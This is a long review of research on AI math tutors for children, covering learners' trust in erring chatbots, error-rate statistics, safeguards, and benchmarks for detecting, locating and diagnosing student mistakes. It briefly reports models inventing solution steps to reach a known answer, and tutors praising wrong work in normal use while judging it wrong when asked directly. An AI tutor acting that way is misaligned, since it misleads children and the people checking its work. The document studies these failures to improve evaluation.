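
Tiffany Li and collaborators built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants were college students and other adults. Although they had an online textbook, could search the web and received a small bonus for reporting errors, they had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, while a group with an error-free chatbot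 got 60 to 66 percent. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), the paper on the experiment, reports that undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with something they already knew, which does little to protect beginners from errors. Errors also did more harm to people with less prior knowledge. Li suggests using such chatbots only later in a course, once learners know the basics. That advice would be hard to follow with a children's tutor, because children tend to need help most when a topic is new.

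In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19. Each student saw eight puzzles meant for grades 7 and 8, each with a ChatGPT solution. Four of the solutions were correct, and four were plausible but wrong. The students adopted 52 percent of the wrong solutions. Half the students had first read a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Those who read it adopted slightly fewer wrong solutions than the others (49 percent, against 56), a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample. But they also rejected 37 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 19 percent in the other group.

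The results for children seem better in a study by Helal and colleagues, in which a robot presented GPT-3.5's answers to 77 children aged about 7 to 11 at an English primary school. The children wrote down their own answer to each question, heard the robot's and then rated it. They recognized 72 percent of the wrong answers as wrong, and 81 percent when they had solved the problem correctly themselves.

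The study is less reassuring about children who haven't solved the problem, and they are the ones a tutor mostly helps. According to the counts in Helal and colleagues' charts, children who had got the question wrong rejected 64 percent of the robot's wrong answers, but they also rejected 44 percent of its right ones. Many of them had probably noticed only that the robot's answer differed from their own. They also had much more reason to suspect errors than a child whose tutor has given many good explanations, because about half the robot's answers were faulty and it apologized each time.

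Other evidence on children and chatbots is more limited. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children trusted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), students using a chatbot about dinosaurs, astronomy and shoes generally trusted it, though some tested it with questions they could already answer. This is a sensible strategy, but a child learns little from it about how the tutor handles unfamiliar topics.

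### Confidence and correction

Language models usually sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, so it matters how children respond to confidence. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women who disagreed about unfamiliar animals, one confidently and one hesitantly. Children who knew nothing else about the women sided with the confident one on 59 percent of trials. Other children first watched the confident woman get four familiar facts wrong, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman got them right. The younger half of this group chose between the women at random, but the older half, those over about five years and two months, sided with the confident woman only 32 percent of the time.

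So by the start of kindergarten, many children can discount a speaker's confidence if they have seen that speaker be confidently wrong. But these children already knew where whales live, and a child new to fractions lacks the knowledge to check a tutor. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. Adults trusted the one who had sounded unsure when she was wrong, while five- and six-year-olds trusted the one who always sounded sure. All of these speakers were people, and children may treat a chatbot differently. When Haber and colleagues had children choose between a voice assistant's explanations and a teacher's, the six-year-olds leaned more toward the teacher than the four-year-olds did.

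A child may keep part of a wrong explanation even after a tutor or teacher corrects it. In Helal and colleagues' study, the robot read out the right answer after each error and a researcher discussed it with the children, but they took no later test, so the study doesn't show whether the wrong explanation had any lasting effect. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same lesson, add an error and its correction for one group, and test both a week later on new problems. Deliberately misleading children is hard to justify, so a developer might instead follow up students whose real sessions contained an error that the tutor corrected, and compare them with similar students who had error-free sessions on the same problem.

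### Measuring a rare error

A good tutor rarely makes mathematical errors, so a sample of its replies can contain none even when the error rate isn't zero. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n replies is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 replies without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.5 percent takes 600 replies without an error.

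Even an error rate of 0.5 percent per reply is high in practice, because a session of 20 replies then has a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.995^20) of containing at least one error. In a class of 25 children who each have one such session, two or three would probably see an error. To keep errors to no more than 1 percent of sessions, a tutor needs a rate of about 0.05 percent per reply. To show that it meets this rate, an evaluator has to check roughly 6,000 replies and find no errors, which takes 50 hours at half a minute per reply.

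When reviewers find errors, they should report a confidence interval along with the error rate. In the UK trial of LearnLM, supervising tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or 0.14 percent, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.32 percent. Comparing two versions of a tutor takes even more replies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, an evaluator would need over 9,000 replies from each version.

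These calculations assume that each reply is independent of the others, but real errors cluster. A tutor that misreads a 7 as a 1 may repeat the mistake for the rest of the session, and one that mishandles negative numbers will do so with many children. Six hundred replies from 30 long sessions on fractions are therefore weaker evidence than 600 replies from 600 different sessions across the curriculum. The sample should also be random. Deliberately tricky cases are the best way to find faults, but the error rate on them is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

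The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60 percent, the bound after they find no errors in a sample rises from 3/n to 5/n. An evaluator can estimate the catch rate by mixing replies with known errors into the sample.

### Safeguards

A calculator or similar tool prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't check whether the tutor chose the right calculation. The US broadcaster KQED reported on an early school trial in which a chatbot solved only half of the math problems correctly, although its arithmetic was wrong just 8 percent of the time. A calculator probably wouldn't have fixed most of those wrong answers. *LeanTutor* (2026) uses a language model for the conversation and leaves the reasoning to a theorem prover, a program that accepts a step only if it follows logically. That system is for mathematical proofs, however, and much of what a K-8 tutor explains,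 such as why a drawing shows sixths, would be hard to put in a form that a theorem prover can check.

Another method is to have the model solve the same problem several times and take the most common answer. In a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, this cut ChatGPT's error rate from 25 percent to zero in basic algebra and from 47 to 2 percent in intermediate algebra. In statistics the rate fell only from 29 to 13 percent. The method removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes the model makes in most attempts. It also checks only the answer, so it would miss a poor explanation that leads to a correct answer, such as "add a zero" to multiply a whole number by 10.

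Giving the tutor a stored solution helps more directly. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* found that the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was most factual when it received both the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right. A small, cheap model can rely on supplied solutions for much of its mathematics. But Gupta and colleagues observed models rejecting correct answers even when they had the solution, and a stored solution that uses one method may make a tutor less likely to accept another. Problems that a child copies from a worksheet or that the tutor has just invented also have no stored solution. Rule-based tutors avoid these errors on the problems they cover, and Gupta and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a rule-based program judges the student's step and the language model only words the feedback.

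A human who reads every message before the child does, as in the LearnLM trial, can catch all these kinds of error, but this loses much of an AI tutor's cost advantage. Reviewing a sample of messages afterwards is cheaper, but any errors it finds have already reached the children. Teachers could more easily approve material that many children will see, such as practice problems and standard explanations.

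The tutor can also warn learners that it may be wrong. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners adopted fewer incorrect responses from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every message doesn't help the learner identify the wrong ones, and it may reduce trust in all of them, as the text about ChatGPT seems to have done in Estonia. Shorter replies also helped, by making errors of logic easier to detect.

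A better signal would appear only when there is reason for doubt, such as when repeated solutions disagree or the tutor can't read the child's handwriting. The children in Ozturk and colleagues' study found a chatbot more trustworthy when its confidence matched its accuracy. Younger children may not interpret the signal as well, given how five- and six-year-olds judged the two witnesses. With them, the tutor should act on the doubt, for instance by asking "Is this a 1 or a 7?" or calling the teacher over.

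## Testing whether the tutor finds and diagnoses the student's error

A tutor that solves problems correctly can still misjudge a child's work. If a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the tutor has to detect the error, locate the first wrong step and diagnose the cause. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly, so an evaluator needs to score each one separately.

### Detection and the mix of right and wrong work

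A detection test gives the model a student's answer, asks whether it is right, and compares the verdict with a label. The result depends heavily on how much of the work in the test set is correct. Lee and colleagues show this in Experiment 1 of MisconceptDialogue, which tested five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026. Each model saw the student's last message, either alone or with some or all of the earlier conversation, and answered "correct", "incorrect" or "ambiguous".

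On Bridge and on 300 dialogues from the BEA 2025 contest, seeing the whole conversation raised every model's score. On MathDial it lowered every model's score. Bridge and the BEA dialogues contain only wrong answers, whereas 1,696 of the 2,262 MathDial responses (75 percent) carried the label "correct". The averages for the five models on MathDial explain the contrast:

| | Last message only | Whole conversation |
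|---|---|---|
| Recall on wrong work (share called wrong) | 0.565 | 0.793 |
| Recall on correct work (share accepted) | 0.444 | 0.202 |
| Accuracy if 75% of the work is correct | 47% | 35% |
| Accuracy if all the work is wrong | 57% | 79% |

The accuracy rows are averages of the recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set. With the last message only, for example, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.444 + 0.25 × 0.565 = 0.47. The same change in behavior lowers accuracy by 12 points on one test set and raises it by 22 on another.

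With more context, the models were just more likely to label any work incorrect. They labeled 79 percent of the wrong work incorrect, but also about 80 percent of the correct work. With the last message alone, the two rates were 57 and 56 percent. The models could not distinguish correct work from wrong work in either condition. The best of the five scored 63 percent on MathDial, while a program that always answered "correct" would have scored 75 percent.

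Scores this close to chance could also come from bad labels. Every MathDial conversation starts from a wrong solution, and Lee and colleagues don't explain how they decided which responses were correct. If the labels describe something other than the message the model saw, even a perfect judge would score near chance.

The BEA data raise a different problem, because the contest's labels describe tutor replies, not student answers. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), a study of AI tutors in a programming course, words a criterion of the same name as "Has the tutor identified or recognized a mistake in the student's response?" A "no" means that the tutor missed a mistake, not that the student made none. Lee and colleagues present their test as following the contest, but they ask whether the student is wrong. Their answer key counts all 300 student responses as incorrect, so the test can't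 detect false alarms, in which a correct answer is judged wrong.

The scores also look low because macro F1 averages over three classes here, and two of them never occur. The highest possible score is therefore 0.333. Qwen-2.5-7B caught 86 percent of the wrong answers in the BEA set and scored 0.309, which is close to that maximum.

More context can help. Bridge records the lesson topic but not the full problem, and nobody can judge a bare "7" without knowing the question. This may be why Phi-4 called only 2 percent of Bridge's answers wrong when given the last message alone, but 33 percent when given everything. But because the set contains no correct work, we can't tell whether the added context improved Phi-4's judgment or just made it more likely to call any answer wrong.

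Test sets therefore need to include correct work, and evaluators should report recall separately for correct and incorrect answers. Teachers and others can then estimate how often a tutor would correct children who were right in their own classroom. If a tutor accepts 95 percent of correct answers and catches 90 percent of wrong ones, 18 percent of its corrections will go to children who were right when one answer in five is wrong, and more than half will when only one in 20 is wrong. The test set also has to be large enough to give reliable results. On a sample of 300 MathDial responses, context seemed to raise Qwen3.5-9B's F1 by 0.10, but on the full set it lowered it by 0.16.

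If a single number is necessary, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is safer than accuracy. With "wrong" as the positive class, it counts true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, whatever the mix of correct and incorrect work. The MathDial averages above give an MCC of about 0.01 with the last message and just below zero with the whole conversation.

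Some newer evaluations include correct student work. The rating guide in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* requires that a tutor not "invent errors" in a correct solution. Raters can mark two replies as equally good because both acknowledge that the student was right.

### Finding the first wrong step

Evaluators usually measure how well a model locates errors by the share of wrong solutions in which it identifies the exact step that a human annotator marked as the first error.

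Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, ran this test on 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems, taken from MathDial. They gave six models the problem and the student's steps, then added the reference solution, and in a further condition replaced the reference with a corrected version of the student's own work. Random guessing would find 18 percent of the errors. The table gives the percentage found by four of the models, all now outdated:

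| Model | Student's work only | With reference solution | With corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

Even when given the correct solution, the best models missed more than a third of the errors. One problem shows why the reference solution helped less than one might expect. A space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the student must find how many kitchens the station has. The reference solution divides 72 by 3 and finishes in three steps. The student calls the number of kitchens in one cylinder x, sets up an equation and solves it correctly in five steps, but then gives x = 5 as the answer for the whole station. Hardly any of the student's steps match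 the reference solution, so comparing the two line by line doesn't reveal the mistake.

To make the corrected version, the model rewrites the student's solution with as few changes as possible, using the reference as a guide. The rewritten solution still uses x and matches the student's until the sixth step, where it multiplies by 3. The student's error is at the first step where the two solutions differ. This method raised Llama3-70B's score a lot, but it raised GPT-4o's by only a point and didn't improve LearnLM-1.5-Pro's. On harder competition problems, though, it raised GPT-4o's score by almost 6 points.

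The method works only if the model's correction fixes the student's error. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialized for solving problems, sometimes left the error in place and invented later steps to reach the known answer. In a manual check, only 70 percent of its corrections were right, compared with over 93 percent for most of the other models, even though it could solve the problems well by itself. Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt.

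The kind of error mattered more. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error well after the step where it occurred, perhaps because each later step followed logically from the misreading. A tutor that misplaced the error in this way would correct a child's arithmetic when the child needed to reread the problem.

The study's title is broader than its evidence. Every solution in the test was wrong, so Srivatsa and colleagues measured whether models could locate an error, not whether they could tell that a solution contained one. The errors also came from ChatGPT rather than children. Scores for current frontier models could be much higher. Developers of small, cheap tutors still have reason to try the corrected solution, since the weakest general-purpose model gained most from it.

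Exact matching can also be too strict. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a tutor based on GPT-4 that flagged step 5 of a solution for counting three good days instead of two. This was a real error, but the annotator had marked step 2, where the solution had already miscounted the days left in the month, so the tutor got no credit. An evaluator can report how often the model identifies the exact step and, separately, how often the step it identifies contains a real error. A tutor that does poorly only on the first measure still points out real errors to the child, though it may leave earlier ones uncorrected.

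### KMP-Bench's combined score

KMP-Bench tests detection and location together and adds a question about the reason for the error. A model first judges whether a solution is correct and, if not, names the first wrong step. It then writes a corrected solution. Shi and colleagues report an F1 score for identifying errors, the share of solutions corrected, and a composite called the MR-Score, which comes from *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark of reasoning about other people's solutions. It is a weighted sum:

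MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × (accuracy on the first wrong step) + w₃ × (accuracy on step and reason)

The MCC here is calculated on the model's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The model gets credit for a reason only if it has also called the solution wrong and named the right step. KMP-Bench's published figures are consistent with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2 × 89.5 + 0.3 × 87.3 + 0.5 × 84.4 = 86.3.

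| Model | F1 | Corrected | MCC × 100 | First wrong step | Step and reason | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.5 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 74.6 | 94.4 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.6 | 89.5 | 77.6 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 90.9 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
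| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 55.9 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 24.1 | 28.6 |

These models are old too, but their results are still useful. Every model corrected more solutions than its F1 score would suggest. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 56 percent with an F1 of 9. A model can produce a correct solution by solving the problem from scratch, without understanding the student's attempt, so the correction rate mostly measures problem solving.

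Most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead is probably real, but it should be discounted somewhat. Gemini wrote the notes that mark the first wrong step and the reason it is wrong, so on those two parts the benchmark partly measures agreement with Gemini. It leads the next-best model by 15 points on step and 17 on reason, but it also leads by 12 points on the MCC, where the final answer can be enough to judge whether a solution is correct.

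Once GPT-4o had found the right step, it gave an acceptable reason 92 percent of the time (62.5 out of 67.6). A "reason" here means what is wrong with the step, not why the child made the error. For the answer 2/5, "The denominators should not have been added" would count as a reason, but the tutor still would not know whether the child was applying the rule for multiplication or thinking about goals and shots.

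### Naming the misconception

Experiment 2 of MisconceptDialogue comes closer to diagnosis. Lee and colleagues gave the same five small models a wrong answer and a list of 55 middle-school algebra misconceptions, and counted how often each model ranked the correct misconception first. The test had 220 examples, four for each misconception. Qwen3.5-9B with plain instructions did best, at 54.5 percent. Random guessing would score less than 2 percent, so the model was clearly using information in the answers. It identified the misconception in all eight procedural examples but in only 46 percent of the 172 conceptual ones.

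Detection scores did not predict these results. Mistral-7B had the best detection F1 on MathDial but was the worst at diagnosis, scoring at most 25.5 percent with any of five prompting methods. Qwen3.5-9B, the best at diagnosis, ranked in the middle on detection. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two tasks draw on different abilities. This is to be expected because a model can detect an error by solving the problem and comparing its answer with the student's, but to diagnose the error, it has to reconstruct a wrong procedure that would produce exactly the student's answer.

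The experiment itself is weak evidence, though. All five models detected errors at about chance level on MathDial, so their ranking there mostly reflects how often each answered "correct". The two tests also used different kinds of problem, and five models are too few to show whether a correlation exists. Formatting affected the scores too. Mistral-7B wrapped its choices in extra text, and strict matching gave it zero under three of the five prompts until the researchers loosened the rule. An evaluator should read some of the answers the scoring program rejected before concluding that a model can't diagnose errors.

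Much of the data for this kind of work comes from Eedi, the learning platform that also supplied the chats for Scarlatos and colleagues' study of simulated students. Eedi's *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights* explains that the platform's multiple-choice questions pair each wrong option with a misconception. For example, a child who picks 13 for 5 × 4 + 6 ÷ 2 has probably worked from left to right, getting 20, then 26, then 13.

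Eedi ran a public contest in 2024 in which programs had to match wrong answer options to a list of 2,587 misconceptions. Programs were scored by mean average precision (MAP). With one right label per item, a program earns 1 if it ranks that label first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and nothing if the label falls below a cutoff. The 13th-placed team scored 0.56, according to CLIST's *Eedi* (2024), a page of contest standings. In a 2025 contest on students' written explanations, the best of more than 1,850 teams scored above 0.94, as The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) reports. The later contest covered only 15 questions, and teams could train on many labeled responses to those same questions. Its higher score doesn't show that programs had nearly solved diagnosis, because a tutor also has to handle problems that nobody has labeled.

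*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. The researchers collected 922 Eedi conversations in which a human tutor was fairly or completely sure of the student's misconception. The tutors used 546 different labels, and none of the labels in the test set appeared in the training set. The researchers' system writes its own description of the misconception, retrieves the labels with the most similar wording, and has a language model reorder them. A small Qwen model trained for the job did best overall. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose directly from all 546 labels, it put the right one first less often than a simple keyword search did.

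Two diagnoses can be worded similarly but describe different mistakes. In one conversation, a student had answered 14 for 7². The tutor's label was that the student confuses squaring with doubling, while the system's was that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. Both mistakes give 14 for 7², but for 7³ a child who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21, and a child who thinks a small raised number means "double it" would answer 14 again. The conversation never reached such a question because the tutor explained the method straight away. In another case, the system's diagnosis was that the student adds numerators and denominators, while the tutor's label was that the student forgets to change the numerators when finding equivalent fractions. For 1/2 + 1/3, the first mistake gives 2/5 and the second gives 2/6.

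An evaluator can avoid arguments about wording by having the model predict the child's next wrong answer. *MalruleLib* (2026) does this on a large scale by turning misconceptions into small programs that carry out the faulty procedure on new problems. Models' accuracy fell by 10 to 21 points when the new problem had a different form from the one they had seen. Accuracy rose by 3 to 15 points when models saw the student's steps, which is a good reason for tutors to ask children to show their work.

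### Slips and missing evidence

More recent models tend to find deep confusion where there is none. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) used 100 student responses from transcripts of real online tutoring. Two researchers sorted the responses by the cause of the error, such as a procedural slip, a wrong choice of operation or a conceptual gap, and used "not applicable" when the transcript held too little evidence. They agreed with a kappa of 0.588 and settled the 29 disputed cases by discussion.

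GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then reached kappas of 0.524 to 0.597 with the settled labels. The two researchers had agreed with each other about as well, so the task is hard for anyone working from a transcript. But the models agreed much better among themselves, with kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, because they made the same mistakes. A majority vote of the three was no better than the best of them, and neither was a newer Gemini model at its maximum reasoning setting. Evaluators who label a test set with several models and treat agreement as proof will build these shared mistakes into the answer key.

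The models were biased toward diagnosing conceptual gaps. They gave that label to 61 percent of the procedural slips, although the set had only six, and to 35 percent of the cases that the researchers had called impossible to judge. In one of those cases, a student had correctly said that 6 divided by 2 is 3 and was partway through the next step when the recording became unclear. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A tutor that does this will reteach things the child already knows, and one of the teachers and tutors Cohn and colleagues interviewed worried that children would start to think "I'm bad at math".

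### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A detection test based on final answers misses children who are right by luck. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) looked for such children in 20,964 real student responses, with explanations, to 15 Eedi questions. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and making the result negative because the numbers were negative. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

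Human raters found 343 such cases, under 2 percent of the total, and 71 percent of them came from two questions. In both, a common faulty method gives the right answer for the numbers chosen. Question writers can prevent many of these cases by trying known faulty methods on each question before using it and changing the numbers if one gives the right answer.

Gemini 3 Flash detected the flawed reasoning in 84 percent of a test sample of 61 cases and accepted 94 percent of the responses with sound reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B detected as many flawed cases but accepted only 55 percent of the sound responses. Small models trained on Eedi's data detected under 58 percent of the flawed cases, apparently because they had learned to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning.

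Even with Gemini's result, a tutor would raise more false alarms than it caught genuine cases, because genuine cases are so rare. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about four false alarms for each genuine case. Their figures suggest a ratio nearer three if the tutor screens only correct answers. In 1,000 responses, it would wrongly question about 36 of the 600 correct answers with sound reasoning and catch about 14 of the 16 with faulty reasoning. Whether this is a problem depends on what the tutor does next. Telling 36 children that they have a misconception would be harmful, but asking them to try (−5) − (−8) takes little time and shows whether they have one.

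### Whether a diagnosis changes the tutoring

A diagnosis is useful only if the tutor acts on it. In experiment 4 of MisconceptDialogue, Lee and colleagues had each of the five small tutors teach simulated students with known misconceptions in 106 scenarios. After a conversation of up to five turns, the student tried a new problem, and a language model judged whether the answer showed understanding. Stricter scoring gave far lower success rates in experiment 3.

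| What the tutor received | Students who succeeded |
|---|---|
| The correct diagnosis | 76.6% |
| A wrong diagnosis of the same general type | 80.8% |
| No diagnosis | 78.5% |

The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers then repeated the test with the diagnosis at the top of the instructions and an explicit order to address it. Success averaged 81.7 percent with the correct diagnosis and 82.1 percent with the wrong one. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is a benefit of about 4 points from the correct diagnosis. Results varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B did 14 points worse with the wrong diagnosis than with the correct one, while Mistral-7B did 7.5 points better.

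The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, the simulated students may have recovered anyway, or the judge may have missed the difference. Lee and colleagues did check that the students rarely succeeded without tutoring (6.6 percent), but they tested this with no conversation rather than an empty one of the same length. A tutor may also have ignored the wrong diagnosis for the good reason that it didn't fit the student's work.

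This last possibility makes it risky to extend the result to larger models. Only the models of 7 to 14 billion parameters received swapped diagnoses. Two stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, took part in a repeat of experiment 3 but not in the swap. A large model might make better use of a correct diagnosis, or it might recognize a wrong one and teach just as well without it. In the second case, its scores would look the same as those of a weak model that ignores every diagnosis it receives.

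An evaluator can tell these cases apart without a simulated student by reading the tutor's first reply after the swap. If a child wrote 2/5 and the tutor received the false diagnosis "forgets to change the numerators", the reply may follow that diagnosis, address what the child actually did, or be so general that it would suit any error. Only a general reply suggests that the tutor isn't using diagnoses at all.

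### A small test set

A school or developer can build a useful test from about 200 pieces of children's work. The proportions suggested below give enough correct work to measure false alarms and enough of each kind of error to show a serious weakness.

| Kind of item | Number | Example | What the tutor should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 80 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 10/12 | There is no error |
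| Slip | 30 | 1/4 + 1/5 = 9/20, then 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 6/6 | The last addition is wrong, but the method is sound |
| Misconception | 50 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9 | The child adds tops and bottoms and would answer 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4 |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 20 | 16/64 = 1/4, "because you cross out the 6s" | The method fails on other fractions, such as 12/24 |
| Too little evidence | 20 | "um, 12?" | The tutor needs to ask how the child got it |

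Distinguishing slips from misconceptions requires several answers from the same child, because a single wrong answer can't show whether the child makes the mistake consistently. The problems should use numbers for which different causes lead to different wrong answers. For example, 7³ can separate causes that would produce the same wrong answer for 7². Two teachers should label each item separately. If they still disagree after discussing an item, the answer key should accept both diagnoses.

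Evaluators should report four results separately: recall on correct work, recall on wrong work, accuracy on the first wrong step, and the share of misconceptions for which the tutor predicts the child's next answer. A set of this size gives only rough figures, which are enough to reject a poor tutor but not to choose between two good ones. For example, a tutor that wrongly corrects 4 of the 80 correct items has a false alarm rate between 2 and 12 percent, and one that catches 17 of the 20 lucky answers would catch between 64 and 95 percent of such answers in general.

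Evaluators should give the tutor each item twice, once as a direct question ("Is this right? If not, where and why did it go wrong?") and once as a child's message in the product's normal setting. A tutor may correctly label an answer of 2/5 as wrong when an evaluator asks whether it is right, but still reply "Great thinking!" when a child writes it.

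## Rating the tutor's reply to an error

After a tutor has identified the mistake in 2/5 and its cause, it still has to reply to the child. Many different replies could be reasonable, so there is no answer key to grade them against. Researchers therefore rate each reply on several dimensions, which are separate questions such as whether the reply gives the answer away.

### Eight questions about one reply

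*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) merged four earlier rating schemes into eight dimensions and used them to build a benchmark called MRBench. The table applies the dimensions to sample replies to the child who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. These replies are illustrations, not items from the benchmark.

| Dimension | What the rater asks | A reply that passes | A reply that fails |
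|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognize a mistake? | "Not quite." | "Great thinking!" |
| Mistake location | Does it point to the real mistake? | "Look again at how you got the 5." | "Something went wrong somewhere." |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it give the final answer? | "What size pieces could we cut both into?" | "It's 5/6." |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct, relevant help? | "Halves and thirds are different-sized pieces." | "Try harder." |
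| Actionability | Is it clear what to do next? | "Draw 1/2 and 2/5. Which is bigger?" | "Fractions can be tricky." |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the student wrote? | "You added 2 and 3 to get 5." | "Why did you write 3/6?" |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging? | "Good, you showed me what you tried." | "That's a silly answer." |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | "Hmm, let's look at that 5." | "Error in denominator." |

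Most dimensions have the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no". The published scores count only the best label, so a reply labeled "to some extent" gets no credit.

The raters' guide shows how broad some of the dimensions are. In one example, a student works out that 3 kg of apples cost $6 but then uses $6 as the price of 1 kg. Under the guide, a tutor who points out that the $6 is for 3 kg, or who asks what the 3 kg cost, has provided guidance. A hint with a wrong figure counts as guidance "to some extent", and praise alone doesn't count.

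MRBench has 192 conversations, 60 from Bridge and 132 from MathDial, and each stops where the student has made a mistake or become confused. Seven language models were each told to write the tutor's next message in at most one sentence. Maurya and colleagues added replies from expert teachers and, for the Bridge conversations, from the novice tutors, for a total of 1,596 replies. Four trained annotators rated them. On 40 conversations that two annotators rated independently, their average kappa was 0.71.

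### How the tutors compared

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still a useful test of the rubric. Each figure is the percentage of replies with the desired label.

| Tutor | Identifies mistake | Locates it | Withholds answer | Guides | Actionable | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teachers | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 79 |
| Novice tutors (Bridge only) | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 50 |
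| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 90 |
| Mistral | 93 | 73 | 86 | 64 | 70 | 87 |
| Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 95 | 59 | 61 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 55 | 74 | 45 | 43 | 81 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 | 57 |
| Phi-3 | 29 | 26 | 74 | 18 | 12 | 40 |

GPT-4 was good at finding mistakes but gave away the answer in 47 percent of its replies, so Maurya and colleagues call it a good question-answering system and a relatively poor tutor. Llama-3.1-405B did best overall.

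Llama-3.1-405B also scored higher than the expert teachers on most of these dimensions. Its replies may have been better, or the teachers may have lost points because they often address a mistake without announcing it. One human reply in this data, "Why are you adding 10mph?", directs the student to the faulty step, but a strict rater could say that it never identifies a mistake. The rubric favors replies that spell everything out, and the models' replies were longer. GPT-4's averaged 198 characters, compared with 85 for the experts'.

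The main results list expert teachers as encouraging in 92 percent of replies, but this is almost certainly a misprint. The separate results for the two datasets are 14 and 11 percent, which average to 12, and the other tutors' averages match their separate results. So expert teachers were mostly neutral, while novices, with their stock "Good try", were encouraging in 90 percent of replies. An evaluator who rewards encouragement for its own sake would therefore prefer the novices to the experts.

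Newer models have closed some of these gaps. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, on similar conversations from a 2025 contest and used a trained program to grade their replies. All four identified the mistake in over 91 percent of replies. Their weakest dimension was actionability, at 46.5 to 63.5 percent.

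### MathTutorBench and its reward model

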